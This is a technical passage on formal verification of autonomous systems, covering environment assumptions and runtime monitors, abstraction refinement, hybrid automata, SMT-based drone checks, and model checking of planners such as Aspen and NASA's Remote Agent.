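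In the 2021 version, the second assumption was that the driver accelerates at some point before the car reaches the speed limit, rather than that the driver never presses both pedals at once. Ferrando and colleagues justify this by saying that a car must have accelerated to reach the limit. But this agent can accelerate without the driver, so the assumption excludes an ordinary journey in which the cruise control brings the car up to the limit by itself. The check without assumptions covers that journey and also succeeded. If that larger check had been too slow to run, the most common use of the system would not have been checked.

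The same paper describes a simulation in which the Mars rover Curiosity patrols four points, moving its mast and arm along the way. The simulation has eight percepts, and so 256 possible sets of percepts. Without constraints on the environment, AJPF ran out of memory. With nine constraints, it finished in 51 seconds after exploring 10,438 states. Some constraints are harmless, such as the one that the rover never perceives its mast as both open and closed. Others assume that the hardware works, such as the one that the command to open the mast always leads to the percept that it is open.

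### One specification for the model and the monitor

If the environment model is based on a false assumption, the proof may miss a serious fault. Ferrando and colleagues give the example of software that crashes when the driver presses both pedals. The proof will miss this crash if the model leaves out the case where both are pressed.

They respond with runtime verification, in which a program called a monitor watches the running system and reports any event that breaks a specification. The engineer writes the assumptions once, and software uses them to generate both the environment for AJPF and the monitor for the finished system. Both therefore encode the same assumptions, unless the generator has a bug.

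The common specification is a trace expression, which describes a set of permitted sequences of events. Here an event is a percept appearing or vanishing, or an action by the agent. An engineer builds larger expressions from smaller ones with a few operators:

- ϑ:τ permits an event of type ϑ followed by anything that τ permits.
- τ₁∨τ₂ permits whatever either expression permits.
- τ₁∧τ₂ permits only what both permit.
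- τ₁|τ₂ permits the events of both, interleaved in any order.

The monitor stores one expression, which describes what may happen next. After each permitted event, it replaces the expression with the one for the rest of the run. If the expression does not permit an event, the monitor reports a violation.

For the assumption that the driver accelerates only when it is safe, the monitor needs three states.

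| Percepts that currently hold | Events that move to another state | Event that violates the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | "Safe" appears | "Driver accelerates" appears |
| Only "safe" | "Driver accelerates" appears, or "safe" vanishes | None |
| Both | "Driver accelerates" vanishes | "Safe" vanishes |

The situation in the last row occurs on real roads when a driver is already accelerating and the car in front slows down, making the gap too small. The assumption becomes false even though the driver has done nothing new.

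To produce the environment for AJPF, the generator lists every set of percepts that the assumptions allow and writes Java code that picks one of them at random. If one percept has to come before another, the code records whether the first has occurred. If an action must cause a percept, the code checks the agent's last action and leaves out the sets without that percept. Trace expressions are hard to write by hand, so the 2021 paper by Ferrando and colleagues adds a simpler language whose statements are close to English, such as "when car believes driver_accelerates it believes safe". A compiler turns these statements into a trace expression.

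### A faulty program that passes the check

Ferrando and colleagues changed the cruise control to see whether the monitor would catch a false assumption. The original program ignored the accelerator pedal when acceleration was unsafe, and it braked in unsafe conditions even if the driver was pressing that pedal. The researchers removed both restrictions because many people think an autonomous vehicle should not overrule its driver.

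The new program violates the property about braking because the car never brakes if the driver keeps accelerating in an unsafe situation. AJPF could not verify the program in the unstructured environment, but it did verify it in the structured one, where the driver accelerates only when it is safe. When the program was then run in a motorway simulator, a driver could cause a crash by accelerating in unsafe conditions. The monitor reported the violation at the moment of the unsafe acceleration.

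The monitor detected the violation but did not prevent the crash. A violation means the system has entered a situation the proof does not cover, and someone has to decide in advance what should happen then. Dennis lists three options: record the event for later analysis, hand control to a human, or switch to a fail-safe mode. Handing over control makes little sense in this example because the human is pressing the pedal. If the violation occurs during testing, the engineer can correct the assumption, generate a new environment and run AJPF again.

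The monitor is fast enough to be practical. For the cruise control, it took about 0.5 milliseconds on average to process an event, and this time did not increase as the run got longer.

A more serious limitation is that the monitor receives only percepts. If a faulty sensor reports that an unsafe gap is safe, the driver's acceleration looks permissible and the monitor reports no violation. The monitor therefore does not answer the objection about false beliefs. It tests only whether the stream of percepts has the expected pattern, so establishing whether the percepts are true requires analysing the sensors.

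The monitor also reacts only to events, so it can fail to detect that an expected event hasn't occurred. In the Curiosity simulation, Ferrando and colleagues made the mast fail to open. After the command to open it, the specification permitted only one event, the percept that the mast was open. That percept never came, but the monitor reported a violation only when the rover issued its next driving command. If the rover had stood still and waited for the mast, the monitor would not have reported a violation.

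### Finding the assumptions

In all these cases, people chose the percepts and wrote the assumptions by hand. Dennis and colleagues wanted to automate the choice of percepts so that nobody could overlook an input. An omission would be worse than a false assumption, because a percept missing from the list does not appear in any formula. In *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) mention an automated tool for ordinary software, the Bandera Environment Generator, which builds restricted environments for Java programs. They preferred to write assumptions by hand and test them against the real environment because this method suits any system, although it takes more work.

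More recently, *Varanus* (2025) makes monitors easier to produce with a tool that builds them from specifications in CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), a notation for systems whose parts interact through events. Engineers can reuse a specification from the design stage unchanged. The paper applies the tool to a simulated rover that inspects a nuclear waste store. Build time grows roughly linearly with the number of states and transitions in the specification, and the time to check each event is roughly constant. Such a monitor can reveal a false assumption about the environment only if an engineer has written that assumption into the specification.

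## Turning continuous space and motion into finitely many states

The environments in the previous section contain only percepts, so a formula checked against them cannot refer to the robot's actual position. Proving that a robot stays clear of a wall requires a model that includes the robot's position, which can take infinitely many values. The usual solution is to divide space into cells and record only which cell the robot is in. Time becomes a sequence of steps of fixed length, and speed becomes the distance, or range of distances, that the robot can cover in one step.

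### Abstraction functions

An abstraction function α maps each state s of the original model to a state α(s) of a simpler one. The original states are known as concrete and the simpler ones as abstract. If the robot is at 3.7 m and the simpler model has a cell from 0 to 5 m, α maps the robot's state to that cell. A proof about the abstract model carries over to the original under three conditions:

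- If s can step to s′, then α(s) can step to α(s′).
- If s is a starting state, so is α(s).
- All concrete states that share an abstract state agree on the facts that the property mentions.

The first two conditions make the abstract model an over-approximation, and they are enough for safety. Applying α to each state in any run of the original model gives a run of the abstract model, and by the third condition the same facts hold at each moment. If the original could collide after seven steps, so could the abstract model.

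A coarse grid may not meet these conditions. For example, the model with the 5 by 5 grid described earlier has no run in which both humans fall into the hole, although this happened in the arena.

### A robot that stops before a wall

Suppose a robot drives toward a wall 10 m away. It starts anywhere in the first 5 m, moves 0.8 m per step and stops once it has reached 8 m. If x is its position, then

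next x = x + 0.8 if x < 8, and next x = x otherwise.

The last move begins below 8 m, so the robot always stops before reaching 8.8 m. The property to prove is □¬(x ≥ 10), meaning the robot never hits the wall.

An engineer might start with three abstract states, one for each of the cells [0,5) and [5,10) and one for the wall. The notation [a,b) means every position from a up to but not including b. The engineer might also abstract the robot's program and its motion separately.

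| Cell | Commands the program may give | Where a drive command may lead |
|---|---|---|
| [0,5) | Drive | [0,5) or [5,10) |
| [5,10) | Drive or stop | [5,10) or the wall |

The program may give a drive command in the second cell, [5,10), because some positions there are below 8 m. The command may lead to the wall because some positions in the same cell are at 9.2 m or beyond. The checker combines these two possibilities and reports the run [0,5) → [5,10) → wall. This counterexample is spurious because no position is both below 8 m and within 0.8 m of the wall.

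Abstracting the program and the motion together would have avoided the false alarm, because no concrete state in [5,10) can step to the wall. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2003) shows the same effect with a car and a traffic light. One can still prove that the car never drives on red after abstracting the two together, but not after abstracting each separately. Tools often abstract each part separately anyway, because the exact abstraction of the combined system usually takes too long to compute.

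Splitting the second cell at 8 m removes the false alarm. The robot always drives in [5,8) and stops in [8,10), and a drive command from [5,8) takes it to less than 8.8 m. Any split between 8 m and 9.2 m would also work.

The same cells prove safety for steps of any length up to 2 m, even if the length varies, so the engineer does not need to know the robot's exact speed. But the model assumes that the robot stops instantly. A robot that needed another 1.5 m to brake could hit the wall, and smaller cells would not reveal this because the original model also omits braking distance.

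### Why "eventually" is harder to prove

The robot also satisfies ◇(x ≥ 8), since it reaches 8 m after at most ten steps. The model with the extra split still produces a counterexample. A robot at 5 m moves to 5.8 m, which is in the same cell, so the abstract state [5,8) has a self-loop. An abstract run can repeat this self-loop forever without reaching 8 m. The cell [0,5) has a self-loop for the same reason.

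If the checker proves an "eventually" property of the abstract model, the property also holds in the concrete model, just as a safety property would. Clarke and colleagues prove this for models in which every concrete state has a next step. Such proofs are hard to get because merging states creates loops, and a loop that avoids the goal is a counterexample to an "eventually" property.

Requiring a next step matters for machines that can break down. Suppose the robot's battery may die at 6 m and the concrete model has no step from there. The concrete run ends at 6 m, but the corresponding abstract run may continue to 8 m, so a proof about abstract runs would not cover the failure. Modellers can prevent this by adding a step from the dead-battery state back to itself.

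Smaller cells can remove the self-loops. If each cell is 0.8 m wide, the robot leaves it in one step, and ten cells cover the distance to 8 m. If the robot moved only 0.1 m per step, the proof would need 80 cells. If the engineer knows only that the speed is constant and above zero, no finite number of cells is enough.

Another solution is to keep the large cells and add a measure of progress. *On the Refinement of Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* (2008) describes a method of this kind by Kesten, Pnueli and Vardi. For the wall robot, the measure could be the number of steps left before it reaches 8 m. The abstract model records only whether this number has just fallen. The number falls each time the robot goes around the self-loop, and a whole number that never rises can fall only finitely many times before reaching zero, so the checker can rule out the endless run. With such a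 measure, a suitable finite abstraction always exists for a true property, but this method requires people to devise both the measure and the abstraction by hand.

### Predicate abstraction and refinement

Predicate abstraction, which Graf and Saïdi proposed in 1997, builds abstract states from the answers to yes-or-no questions, called predicates, about the concrete state. The model with the extra split corresponds to the predicates x ≥ 5, x ≥ 8 and x ≥ 10. Three predicates have 2³ = 8 combinations of answers, but only four are possible here because, for example, a robot that has reached 8 m has also reached 5 m.

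A tool can use an automatic solver to work out the steps between abstract states. For example, the solver can show that no position x satisfies both 5 ≤ x < 8 and x + 0.8 ≥ 10, so the model needs no step from [5,8) to the wall. A predicate can also compare several quantities, such as the robot's braking distance and the gap to an obstacle. Without such a predicate, the comparison would take many small cells. The inspection robot's percept "too_close" is a predicate on laser readings. A later section applies the technique to neural network policies.

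The remaining problem is choosing the predicates. Counterexample-guided refinement does this automatically, in a loop.

1. The tool builds a first abstraction. Clarke and colleagues take its predicates from the conditions in the program and the property. For the wall robot these are x < 8 and x ≥ 10, so their method would have had the useful split from the start.
2. The checker tests the property on the abstract model. If the property holds, the original satisfies it too and the work is finished.
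3. If the checker finds a counterexample, the tool replays it on the original model, keeping track of all concrete states that can follow it. If some concrete run follows it to the end, the error is real.
4. If the replay runs out of concrete states, the counterexample is spurious. The tool splits the abstract state where the replay failed and returns to the second step.

With the original cells, the replay starts from every position in [0,5). The positions that enter the second cell, [5,10), on the next step lie between 5 m and 5.8 m. The following step moves the robot to between 5.8 m and 6.6 m, which does not reach the wall, so the replay fails in the second cell.

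The tool must now separate the positions that the replay reached from those that caused the false step, here those from 9.2 m onward. A split at 7 m does this and removes the counterexample, but it leaves a longer spurious one in which the robot passes through [5,7) and [7,10) before hitting the wall. A split at 8 m removes both. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the split that adds the fewest abstract states is NP-hard, so they use a faster method that may add more states than necessary.

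Their tool needed only three refinements to find a subtle error in a Fujitsu chip design of about 10,000 lines, which was too large for the ordinary checkers they tried. Other versions of the loop can run forever. *Predicate Abstraction with Under-approximation Refinement* gives a program with finitely many states on which its own procedure never stops adding predicates (y ≥ 0, y + x ≥ 0, y + 2x ≥ 0 and so on).

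### Hybrid automata

Dividing time into steps can hide what happens between them. In a model that checks only where each step ends, a robot that moves 0.8 m per step could pass through a barrier 0.5 m thick. A hybrid automaton avoids this by keeping motion and time continuous. It has a finite set of modes, each with a rule for how the continuous quantities change. Further rules determine when the system can jump to another mode and whether the jump resets any quantity.

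The wall robot needs two modes. In "driving", its position x can grow at any rate between 0.7 and 0.9 m per second, and in "stopped", x stays constant. The robot switches from driving to stopped when x reaches 8 m. A checker computes the whole region that the robot can reach in each mode, instead of visiting positions one at a time.

For many classes of hybrid automata, it is undecidable whether the system can ever reach a bad state, meaning no algorithm can answer correctly in every case. In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) looked for the boundary between the classes where this question is decidable and those where it is not.

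| Class of automaton | What may change continuously | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Timed automata | Clocks that all run at the same rate | Yes |
| Initialized rectangular automata | Quantities whose rates stay within fixed bounds and which are reset whenever those bounds change | Yes |
| Timed automata with one stopwatch | Clocks, plus one that can pause and keep its value | No |

For the second class, the algorithm translates the model into a timed automaton that tracks the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity. The algorithm also requires that the model never compare two quantities whose rates have different bounds.

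Vehicles are hard to model within these restrictions. A robot's position behaves like a stopwatch, changing while the robot drives and keeping its value when the robot stops. A rule that compares the positions of two cars with different speed ranges breaks the ban on comparisons. Individual models with these features can still be easy to check, as the wall robot is, but there is no general algorithm for them.

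Verifying hybrid models of vehicles is undecidable. *Formal Methods for Scalable Synthesis and Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Gu, 2022) therefore converts them into discrete-time over-approximations that a model checker can verify. The thesis handles mission planning in a separate layer and tries the methods on an autonomous quarry. Because the conversion over-approximates the vehicle's motion, a proof that the discrete-time model avoids collisions also holds for the hybrid model, but a collision found in the discrete-time model may be a false alarm.

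Even where a tool gives an answer, complex decisions make hybrid automata very large. Dennis and colleagues point out that tools such as HyTech describe conditions as lists of linear inequalities that must all hold. A decision with more complicated logic has to become a series of modes, even though the vehicle's motion is the same in all of them. An agent with ten yes-or-no beliefs could need up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 modes for a single kind of motion. The checker may then divide each mode further, because the region the vehicle can reach depends on where it was when it entered the mode.

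That dependence also makes it hard to check the control system or the decisions on their own, because the possible entry positions come from the rest of the automaton. The tool PHAVer reduces the problem by replacing either the physical system or the software with a simpler over-approximation while checking the other in detail. Dennis and colleagues do something similar when they check an agent against random percepts.

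### Checking a drone against every layout

*Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues, 2026) leaves the positions of obstacles open and checks a drone's mission against all their possible positions in one query. The drone flies across a three-dimensional grid to a landing point. Its state consists of its position, its battery level and a mode such as "take-off" or "avoiding an obstacle". Fixed rules move the drone one cell closer to its destination, up one cell if an obstacle is in the way, or sideways to avoid a no-fly zone. Obstacles are rectangular blocks on the ground, and no-fly zones are rectangles that apply at every altitude.

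Ul Ain and colleagues turn the whole problem into constraints for an SMT solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of constraints or proves that none exist. The constraints contain one copy of the drone's state for each moment from 0 to K, where K is the number of steps, and leave the sizes and positions of the obstacles and zones as unknowns. The solver then looks for a layout θ and a run X₀, …, X_K such that

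the run follows the drone's rules in layout θ, and the run breaks a mission requirement.

A solution is a specific layout and a flight that fails in it. If there is no solution, the mission succeeds in every permitted layout. Self-loops cause no difficulty because the requirements include landing within K steps, rather than just "eventually".

A single query can cover a huge number of layouts. In one set of ranges, an obstacle has 31 × 31 possible positions, 3 × 3 ground sizes and 3 heights, and a no-fly zone has 31 × 31 positions and 3 × 3 sizes. One obstacle and one no-fly zone give about 224 million layouts, and the experiments used up to four of each.

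Ul Ain and colleagues tested "safe" ranges, which keep everything away from the drone's normal route, and "risky" ranges, which place things on or near it. They allowed four hours per grid.

| Cells per side | Queries on safe ranges | Slowest | Queries on risky ranges | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 7,908 | 7.43 s | 4,861 | 2.20 s |
| 100 | 3,643 | 9.59 s | 3,526 | 2.30 s |
| 125 | 2,285 | 16.43 s | 2,379 | 3.04 s |

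Apart from an occasional timeout, every query on the safe ranges proved that no layout causes a failure, and every query on the risky ranges found a layout that does. This is largely because of how the ranges were chosen. Obstacles far from the route do not disturb the drone, and a failure in a risky range shows only that at least one layout is bad. The results are better evidence that the method is fast than that any drone is safe.

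The model leaves out moving obstacles, speed, wind and the time needed to turn. The drone's rules use the true layout directly, so its sensors cannot miss anything. The drone is a single point, and the solver checks only the grid positions the drone visits, not the space between them. These unchecked gaps may be wider than one cell. In one safe case, the reported route passes through y = 0, 4, 16 and 28, although the model as described allows only one cell per move. If these are consecutive positions, the drone could jump over an obstacle two to four cells wide without the solver detecting a collision. This made no difference in that case, because every obstacle lay at y = 38 or beyond.

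### From laser points to 15 states

*Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (Chandler, Porr and colleagues, 2025) describes a small wheeled robot that plans without putting its surroundings on a grid. A laser scanner on the robot measures the distances around it about five times a second. When an obstacle appears ahead, the robot converts the latest scan into a model with 15 states and runs a model checker on it to decide what to do.

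The conversion asks whether particular regions around the robot contain any laser points. Let x be the distance ahead of the robot and y the distance to its left. The program first shifts the points to where they should be once the robot has driven up to the obstacle. It then collects the points on the left:

P_L = { points with |x| ≤ d_safe and 0 < y ≤ d_max }

Here d_safe is the radius of a safety zone around the robot, and d_max is how far to the side it looks. If P_L is empty, the robot can turn left and drive on. Other regions cover the right side and the space the robot would face after a second turn. In effect, each region gives a predicate that is true when the region is empty, and these predicates determine which of the 15 states count as safe or as open space.

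| What the scan shows | Plan |
|---|---|
| Nothing on at least one side | Turn to a free side and drive on |
| Obstacles close by on both sides | Turn twice in the same direction and drive back |
| Obstacles on both sides, but room to move toward at least one | Turn, drive up to the next obstacle, turn again and drive on |

The robot uses the model checker to find a plan rather than for its usual purpose of finding errors. It gives the checker the property that no path stays safe until it reaches open space. A counterexample is a path that stays safe until it reaches open space, and the robot uses this path as its plan.

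Chandler and colleagues compared this robot with one that reacts to a single obstacle at a time. Each robot made 45 runs starting inside a dead end. The reactive robot had three collisions and the planning robot had none. The planning robot also tended to take a shorter path out. Each robot then made two five-minute runs around a larger enclosure. The reactive robot had six collisions and spent 89 and 79 seconds in a dead end. The planning robot had no collisions and never entered the dead end, although in the second run it spent a total of 12 seconds turning away from the entrance.

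Planning took at most 22 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi 3, a small, cheap computer, and the checker used about 3 kilobytes of memory. An earlier system that connected the general-purpose checker SPIN to a simulated car took about 3 seconds, of which checking took only about 20 milliseconds. Most of the delay came from compiling the model and passing messages. Chandler and colleagues avoided both steps by building a small checker into the robot's program.

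The speed depends on leaving a lot out. The model treats anything farther to the side than d_max as open space, and a flat scan misses objects above or below its plane. The model includes no destination, so the robot only avoids obstacles. It also assumes that nothing else moves, so it treats the way back as clear when the robot plans to turn around.

Chandler and colleagues prove that the robot never alternates endlessly between left and right turns in a corner, but they acknowledge that it could still get into other loops, such as repeatedly turning left and driving straight. They also prove that no obstacle enters the safety zone while the robot drives straight. This requires the robot to react to obstacles within a margin beyond the zone that is at least as long as its movement between two scans, plus any error in that movement. The proof assumes that the robot does not drift sideways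 in the 200 milliseconds between scans. In pilot experiments, however, the real robot veered strongly to the right when driving straight, so an obstacle just outside the region it watches could still enter the safety zone.

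## Modelling a planner that searches for plans

The drone in the previous section followed fixed rules, which Ul Ain and colleagues could give directly to the solver. Many robots and spacecraft instead have a planner that searches. It receives an initial state, a goal and a domain model, which lists the available actions, what each one requires and changes, and the limits on resources such as power. The planner tries combinations of actions until it finds a plan, which is a sequence of actions that reaches the goal within those limits. Another program, the executive, carries out the plan.

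A planner's search is hard to reproduce inside a model checker. In *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*, Pecheur expects a model of the reasoning engine and its data to be laborious to build, prone to errors and so large that a checker could cover few of its states. Engineers can represent the planner in other ways.

| Representation of the planner | What the checker explores | What the check loses |
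|---|---|---|
| Any plan the domain model permits | Every sequence of declared actions | The planner's preferences, and whether it would find a plan at all |
| A contract | Every output that meets a stated condition | Everything about the planner that the condition leaves out |
| The planner's own code | The planner's real decisions in chosen scenarios | Most scenarios, because real code runs slowly |

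If the planner returns only plans that the domain model permits, then allowing every such plan over-approximates the planner, whatever its search strategy.

A contract might state that every route starts at the robot's position, ends at the goal and crosses no known obstacle. The checker then tries every route that fits, as in the rescue rover example in a later section. The result applies to the real planner only if the planner satisfies the contract. A plan validator can test each plan for this before the robot acts on it. This fairly small program steps through the plan and confirms that it solves the problem. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (Wang and Abdulaziz, 2025) mentions validators that researchers have formally proved correct. A contract can also be too strict. If it requires a route for every request and the map has none, no output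 satisfies it. The model then stops, and the checker examines nothing that would have happened afterwards.

Pecheur calls the use of the planner's own code "analytic testing". The real engine runs against a simulated spacecraft, and a test program controls the scheduling and the simulated faults so that it can return to each choice and try the other options. Because this is slow, engineers have to focus on a few typical missions. If the test program cannot read and reset the engine's state, it cannot recognise states it has already visited, so it must cut off each run at an arbitrary length.

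### Why engineers usually check the domain model

Planning engines change little from one mission to the next. Pecheur compares the engine to a compiler, which programmers trust without rechecking it for every program. Specialists can prove the engine's algorithms correct once, but every application needs its own domain model. Fox, Goldberg and colleagues (2005), in *Workshop on Verification and Validation of Model-Based Planning and Scheduling Systems*, report that most errors are in the domain models, which can be inconsistent, incomplete or inaccurate.

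Domain models are also fairly easy to translate because they are already abstract. In an early NASA experiment that Pecheur describes, researchers hand-translated a small robot model, written for a spacecraft planner, for three model checkers. They found several flaws that testing had missed. SMV took 0.05 seconds, while Spin and Murphi took about 30. SMV represents sets of states as logical formulas, which suits planning models because they allow many actions at each step.

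A planner with a correct domain model may still fail to find a plan. Most practical planners use heuristics, rules of thumb that direct the search toward promising options and skip the rest. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) describes the planner on the Mars rover Perseverance, which takes activities in order of priority, puts each one in a time slot that respects the constraints, and never moves it to make room for activities it considers afterwards. Suppose a photograph could be taken at nine or ten o'clock, and a lower-priority measurement only at nine. If such a planner puts the photograph at nine, it will find no slot for the measurement, even though both would have fit with the photograph at ten.

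A heuristic planner can therefore fail either because no plan exists or because its search missed one. A model checker that covers all of a finite domain model can tell these cases apart, but its answer needs careful reading, as a small example shows.

### A drilling rover translated from Aspen into Spin

Aspen is a planner from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. *Automated Testing of Planning Models* (Havelund, Groce and colleagues, 2008) presents Map, a tool that translates Aspen's domain models into Promela, the input language of Spin. They demonstrate it on an imaginary rover with three activities. The rover stores its drilling results in a data buffer until it can uplink them to a spacecraft overhead.

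| Activity | Condition on the buffer | Change in power | Effect on the buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drill | Free and empty | −70 | Full when drilling ends |
| Uplink | Free | −30 | None |
| Charge | None | +25 | None |

Power starts at 75 and must stay between 10 and 100. In each experiment, the rover either performs all three activities, with charging ending before drilling does, or only charges.

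Map turns each activity into a process with a start step and an end step. The start step waits until the activity's conditions hold and then takes the resources it needs. Spin tries every order in which these steps can occur. The translation keeps the order of events but drops their durations. Map leaves any C++ functions in the domain model for the user to rewrite by hand, such as the one in the rover's model that calculates the power for drilling as ten times the depth.

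Havelund and colleagues used Spin to check that no run completes an uplink. As with the wheeled robot in the previous section, a counterexample to this claim is a plan. Spin returned one, but in it the uplink came before any drilling, when the rover had nothing to send. The model allowed this because the uplink activity did not check whether the buffer contained data. They repaired the model by requiring a full buffer before an uplink and emptying it afterwards.

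Havelund and colleagues repeated the check, and Spin reported no errors, which here meant that no plan existed. The three activities leave 75 + 25 − 70 − 30 = 0 units of power, below the minimum of 10. They raised the starting power to 85 and the capacity to 110. Spin then found a plan in which the rover drills, charges and uplinks. Its power goes from 85 to 15, then to 40, then to 10, exactly the minimum. This plan fits within the old capacity of 100, but charging first requires the larger capacity, since 85 + 25 = 110.

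The rover was already short of power in the first check. With 75 units, it could not drill until it had charged, and drilling then left only 30 units, too few for an uplink. The first plan avoided this problem by uplinking immediately, after which the rover could never have drilled. The plan still satisfied the property, which required only an uplink.

### Checks that pass because nothing can happen

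In a third check, Havelund and colleagues looked for a plan that completes an uplink without drilling first. Spin again reported no errors, which this time was the result they wanted. But the check would also have passed on the version with too little power, because no uplink could happen in that version at all.

A check that succeeds for this kind of reason passes vacuously. *How Vacuous is Vacuous?* gives the example of a system that satisfies "every request is followed by an acknowledgment" because it never sends a request. The inspection robot at the start may have the same problem, since its modelled environment may never report an obstacle. Planning models are especially prone to this because many consist of constraints that must all hold together. If the constraints on the initial state contradict each other, there is no initial state, and every property then holds, including "false"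 (lecture slides by Havelund, Pecheur and colleagues, 2000).

Rephrasing the property does not help. Since a planning model contains many dead ends, a property of all runs has to be limited to runs that achieve something useful. Havelund and colleagues give the formula ◇uplink → ◇(drill ∧ ◇uplink). Because the model allows only one uplink, this means that any run with an uplink has a drill before it. The formula is also true if no run has an uplink. It is better to show first that the goal can be reached and only then check whether plans for it are safe.

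Sometimes an engineer wants to show that no plan exists, for example because the "goal" is a dangerous state. This is harder to confirm than a plan, because the proof has to cover every possible sequence of actions and can be exponentially long in the worst case. Wang and Abdulaziz therefore translate the planning problem into timed automata and run an ordinary model checker, which produces a certificate that a formally verified program then checks. They also proved the translation correct, so a bug in the model checker cannot lead to a false claim that no plan exists. One preparatory program, which fills in the specific objects for each action, remains unverified.

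Unlike Map, their translation keeps durations. In their running example, an agent mends fuses in a dark cellar by the light of matches. If it has one match, needs light for the whole repair, and takes longer to mend a fuse than the match burns, no plan exists. A translation that kept only the order of events would allow the repair to end before the match goes out. Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, modified A*, a standard search algorithm, to record a proof that no cheaper plan exists. Proofs of the same kind can show that there is no plan at all.

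### Earth Observer 1

Havelund and colleagues built Map for the Earth Observer 1 satellite, which photographed the Earth and compared new images with old ones to detect changes such as floods and fires. When it found a change, its software set the goal of taking a more detailed image, and Aspen planned how to do so. The domain model had well over 100 activities in about 7,300 lines, which Map turned into about 4,000 lines of Promela.

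The satellite had two imaging instruments that shared a data recorder. The designers wanted to be sure no plan would let one activity read from the recorder while another was writing to it. Havelund and colleagues ran two searches, each on one processor and on eight.

| States explored | One processor | Eight processors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 11.6 minutes | 89 seconds |
| 2.5 billion | 2.6 days | 8 hours |

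Neither search found a violation, but neither covered all the states. Both used bit-state hashing, which saves memory by marking a few bits in a table for each visited state instead of storing the whole state. Two different states can map to the same bits, in which case the checker treats the second as already visited and skips it, along with any states reachable only through it. Any error Spin finds this way is a real error in the model, but finding none doesn't prove that the model has none.

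Havelund and colleagues say their method verifies the absence of unsafe plans "with high probability", but they do not calculate this probability. They also do not give the total number of states, so we cannot tell whether 2.5 billion was most of them or a small fraction. The search was still far broader than the usual procedure, in which engineers had Aspen generate about 100 plans and inspected them by hand.

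The result also depends on the translation. Dropping durations mostly allows events to occur in orders that the real timing would rule out, which can cause false alarms but should not hide a conflict over the recorder. However, mistakes in the functions that users rewrite by hand could hide such a conflict.

### Plans that the planner would never produce

Checking every sequence that the domain model permits can also produce counterexamples that no planner would return. Shrinah and Eder (2018), in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, found one in a NASA study, *Model Checking Artificial Intelligence Based Planners* by Smith, Holzmann and colleagues (2005). The goal was to schedule five activities that each produce a block of data. The buffer could hold four blocks, and two other activities could each free some space. Spin found a sequence in which the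 two space-saving activities ran first, while the buffer was still empty. Four blocks then filled the buffer, leaving no room for the fifth. A planner given this goal would have discarded the sequence because it does not schedule all five activities.

Shrinah and Eder warn that a designer may remove such false alarms by adding restrictions to the domain model, and thereby block plans that the machine needs or introduce new errors.

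As a remedy, they make the goal part of the check. Let p be the safety requirement and g the goal. The checker tests the property

¬(◇¬p ∧ ◇g)

whose counterexamples are runs that both violate p and reach g. They also add the condition ¬g to every transition, so that the model stops as soon as it reaches the goal. Without this condition, the checker could return a run that reaches the goal safely and violates p afterwards.

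The method is demonstrated on a diver who has to photograph a location in an underwater cave and return to the surface. Each swim and each photograph uses up one oxygen tank. The diver drowns if they are anywhere other than the entrance without a full tank at hand.

| What the checker looks for | What it finds |
|---|---|
| A drowning | The diver takes one tank and swims in |
| A drowning and a photograph | The diver takes two tanks, swims in and takes the photograph |
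| A drowning, a photograph and a return to the surface, in any order | The diver completes the mission with four tanks, goes back in and drowns |
| A drowning before the diver has completed the whole mission | Nothing |

Shrinah and Eder conclude that the domain model is safe for this goal and treat the three counterexamples as false alarms. They dismiss the second because they argue that no legitimate goal would leave out the return to the surface, but the domain model does not enforce this. If an operator forgot that half of the goal, the planner could return a plan in which the diver drowns. The second counterexample is therefore a false alarm only if something outside the planner prevents such goals.

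Shrinah and Eder also limit their results to planners that never produce redundant plans, because other planners might add unnecessary and dangerous actions. A plan is redundant if it would still reach the goal with some of its actions deleted. Somebody therefore has to show that the planner meets this restriction. Many planners do not, since a heuristic search can easily produce a redundant plan.

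However, the check only partly enforces this restriction, because stopping the model at the goal rules out unnecessary actions after the goal but not before it. For example, a microwave oven might go into an error state if it starts with the door open, but allow a reset. The checker could return a plan that starts the oven with the door open, resets it, closes the door and starts it again. This plan is redundant, so for a non-redundant planner it is still a false alarm. If the checker finds no counterexample, it has examined plans with detours too, so the safety result holds for any planner that obeys the domain model and stops when it first reaches the goal. That condition is much easier to meet than non-redundancy.

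A more serious limitation is that each check covers only one goal and one initial state. Shrinah and Eder expect that engineers can repeat the check for each goal if there are only a few. But a planner that revises its plan during a mission also starts from many states. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that Perseverance's planner went through 10,688 scheduling cycles in its first 384 plans, or about 28 per plan.

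Adding the goal can make the search longer or shorter. In experiments with artificial models, Spin explored more states than in an ordinary check when there was an error on the way to the goal, because it still had to find a path to the goal after finding the error. When there was no error, it explored fewer states because it never had to search past the goal.

### An error in the executive of Remote Agent

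A good plan can still fail if the executive has a fault. This happened to Remote Agent, the software that controlled the Deep Space 1 probe for a few days in 1999. It consisted of a planner, an executive and a component for diagnosing faults. The five errors mentioned at the start were all in the executive.

Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, describe how they found them in 1997. The executive ran several tasks at once. A task that needed some condition, such as a camera being on, locked it so that no other task could change it. A monitoring program slept until something changed and then compared the locks with the actual condition of the spacecraft. Havelund and colleagues reduced about 3,000 lines of LISP code to 500 lines of Promela and checked two properties:

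- Every task releases its locks before it ends.
- If a locked condition fails, every task that depends on it eventually stops.

Three errors violated the second property, one of them through the following sequence of events.

1. The monitoring program finds that everything is in order.
2. It checks whether any new event has arrived in the meantime, finds none and decides to sleep.
3. Before it falls asleep, a locked condition fails and sends a signal.
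4. The monitoring program goes to sleep without having noticed the signal.

Havelund and colleagues suggested preventing any interruption between the second and fourth steps. A fourth error violated the first property, and the fifth only made the program run some code twice. Only the first four errors depend on unexpected timing between tasks, although the paper's abstract calls all five concurrency errors.

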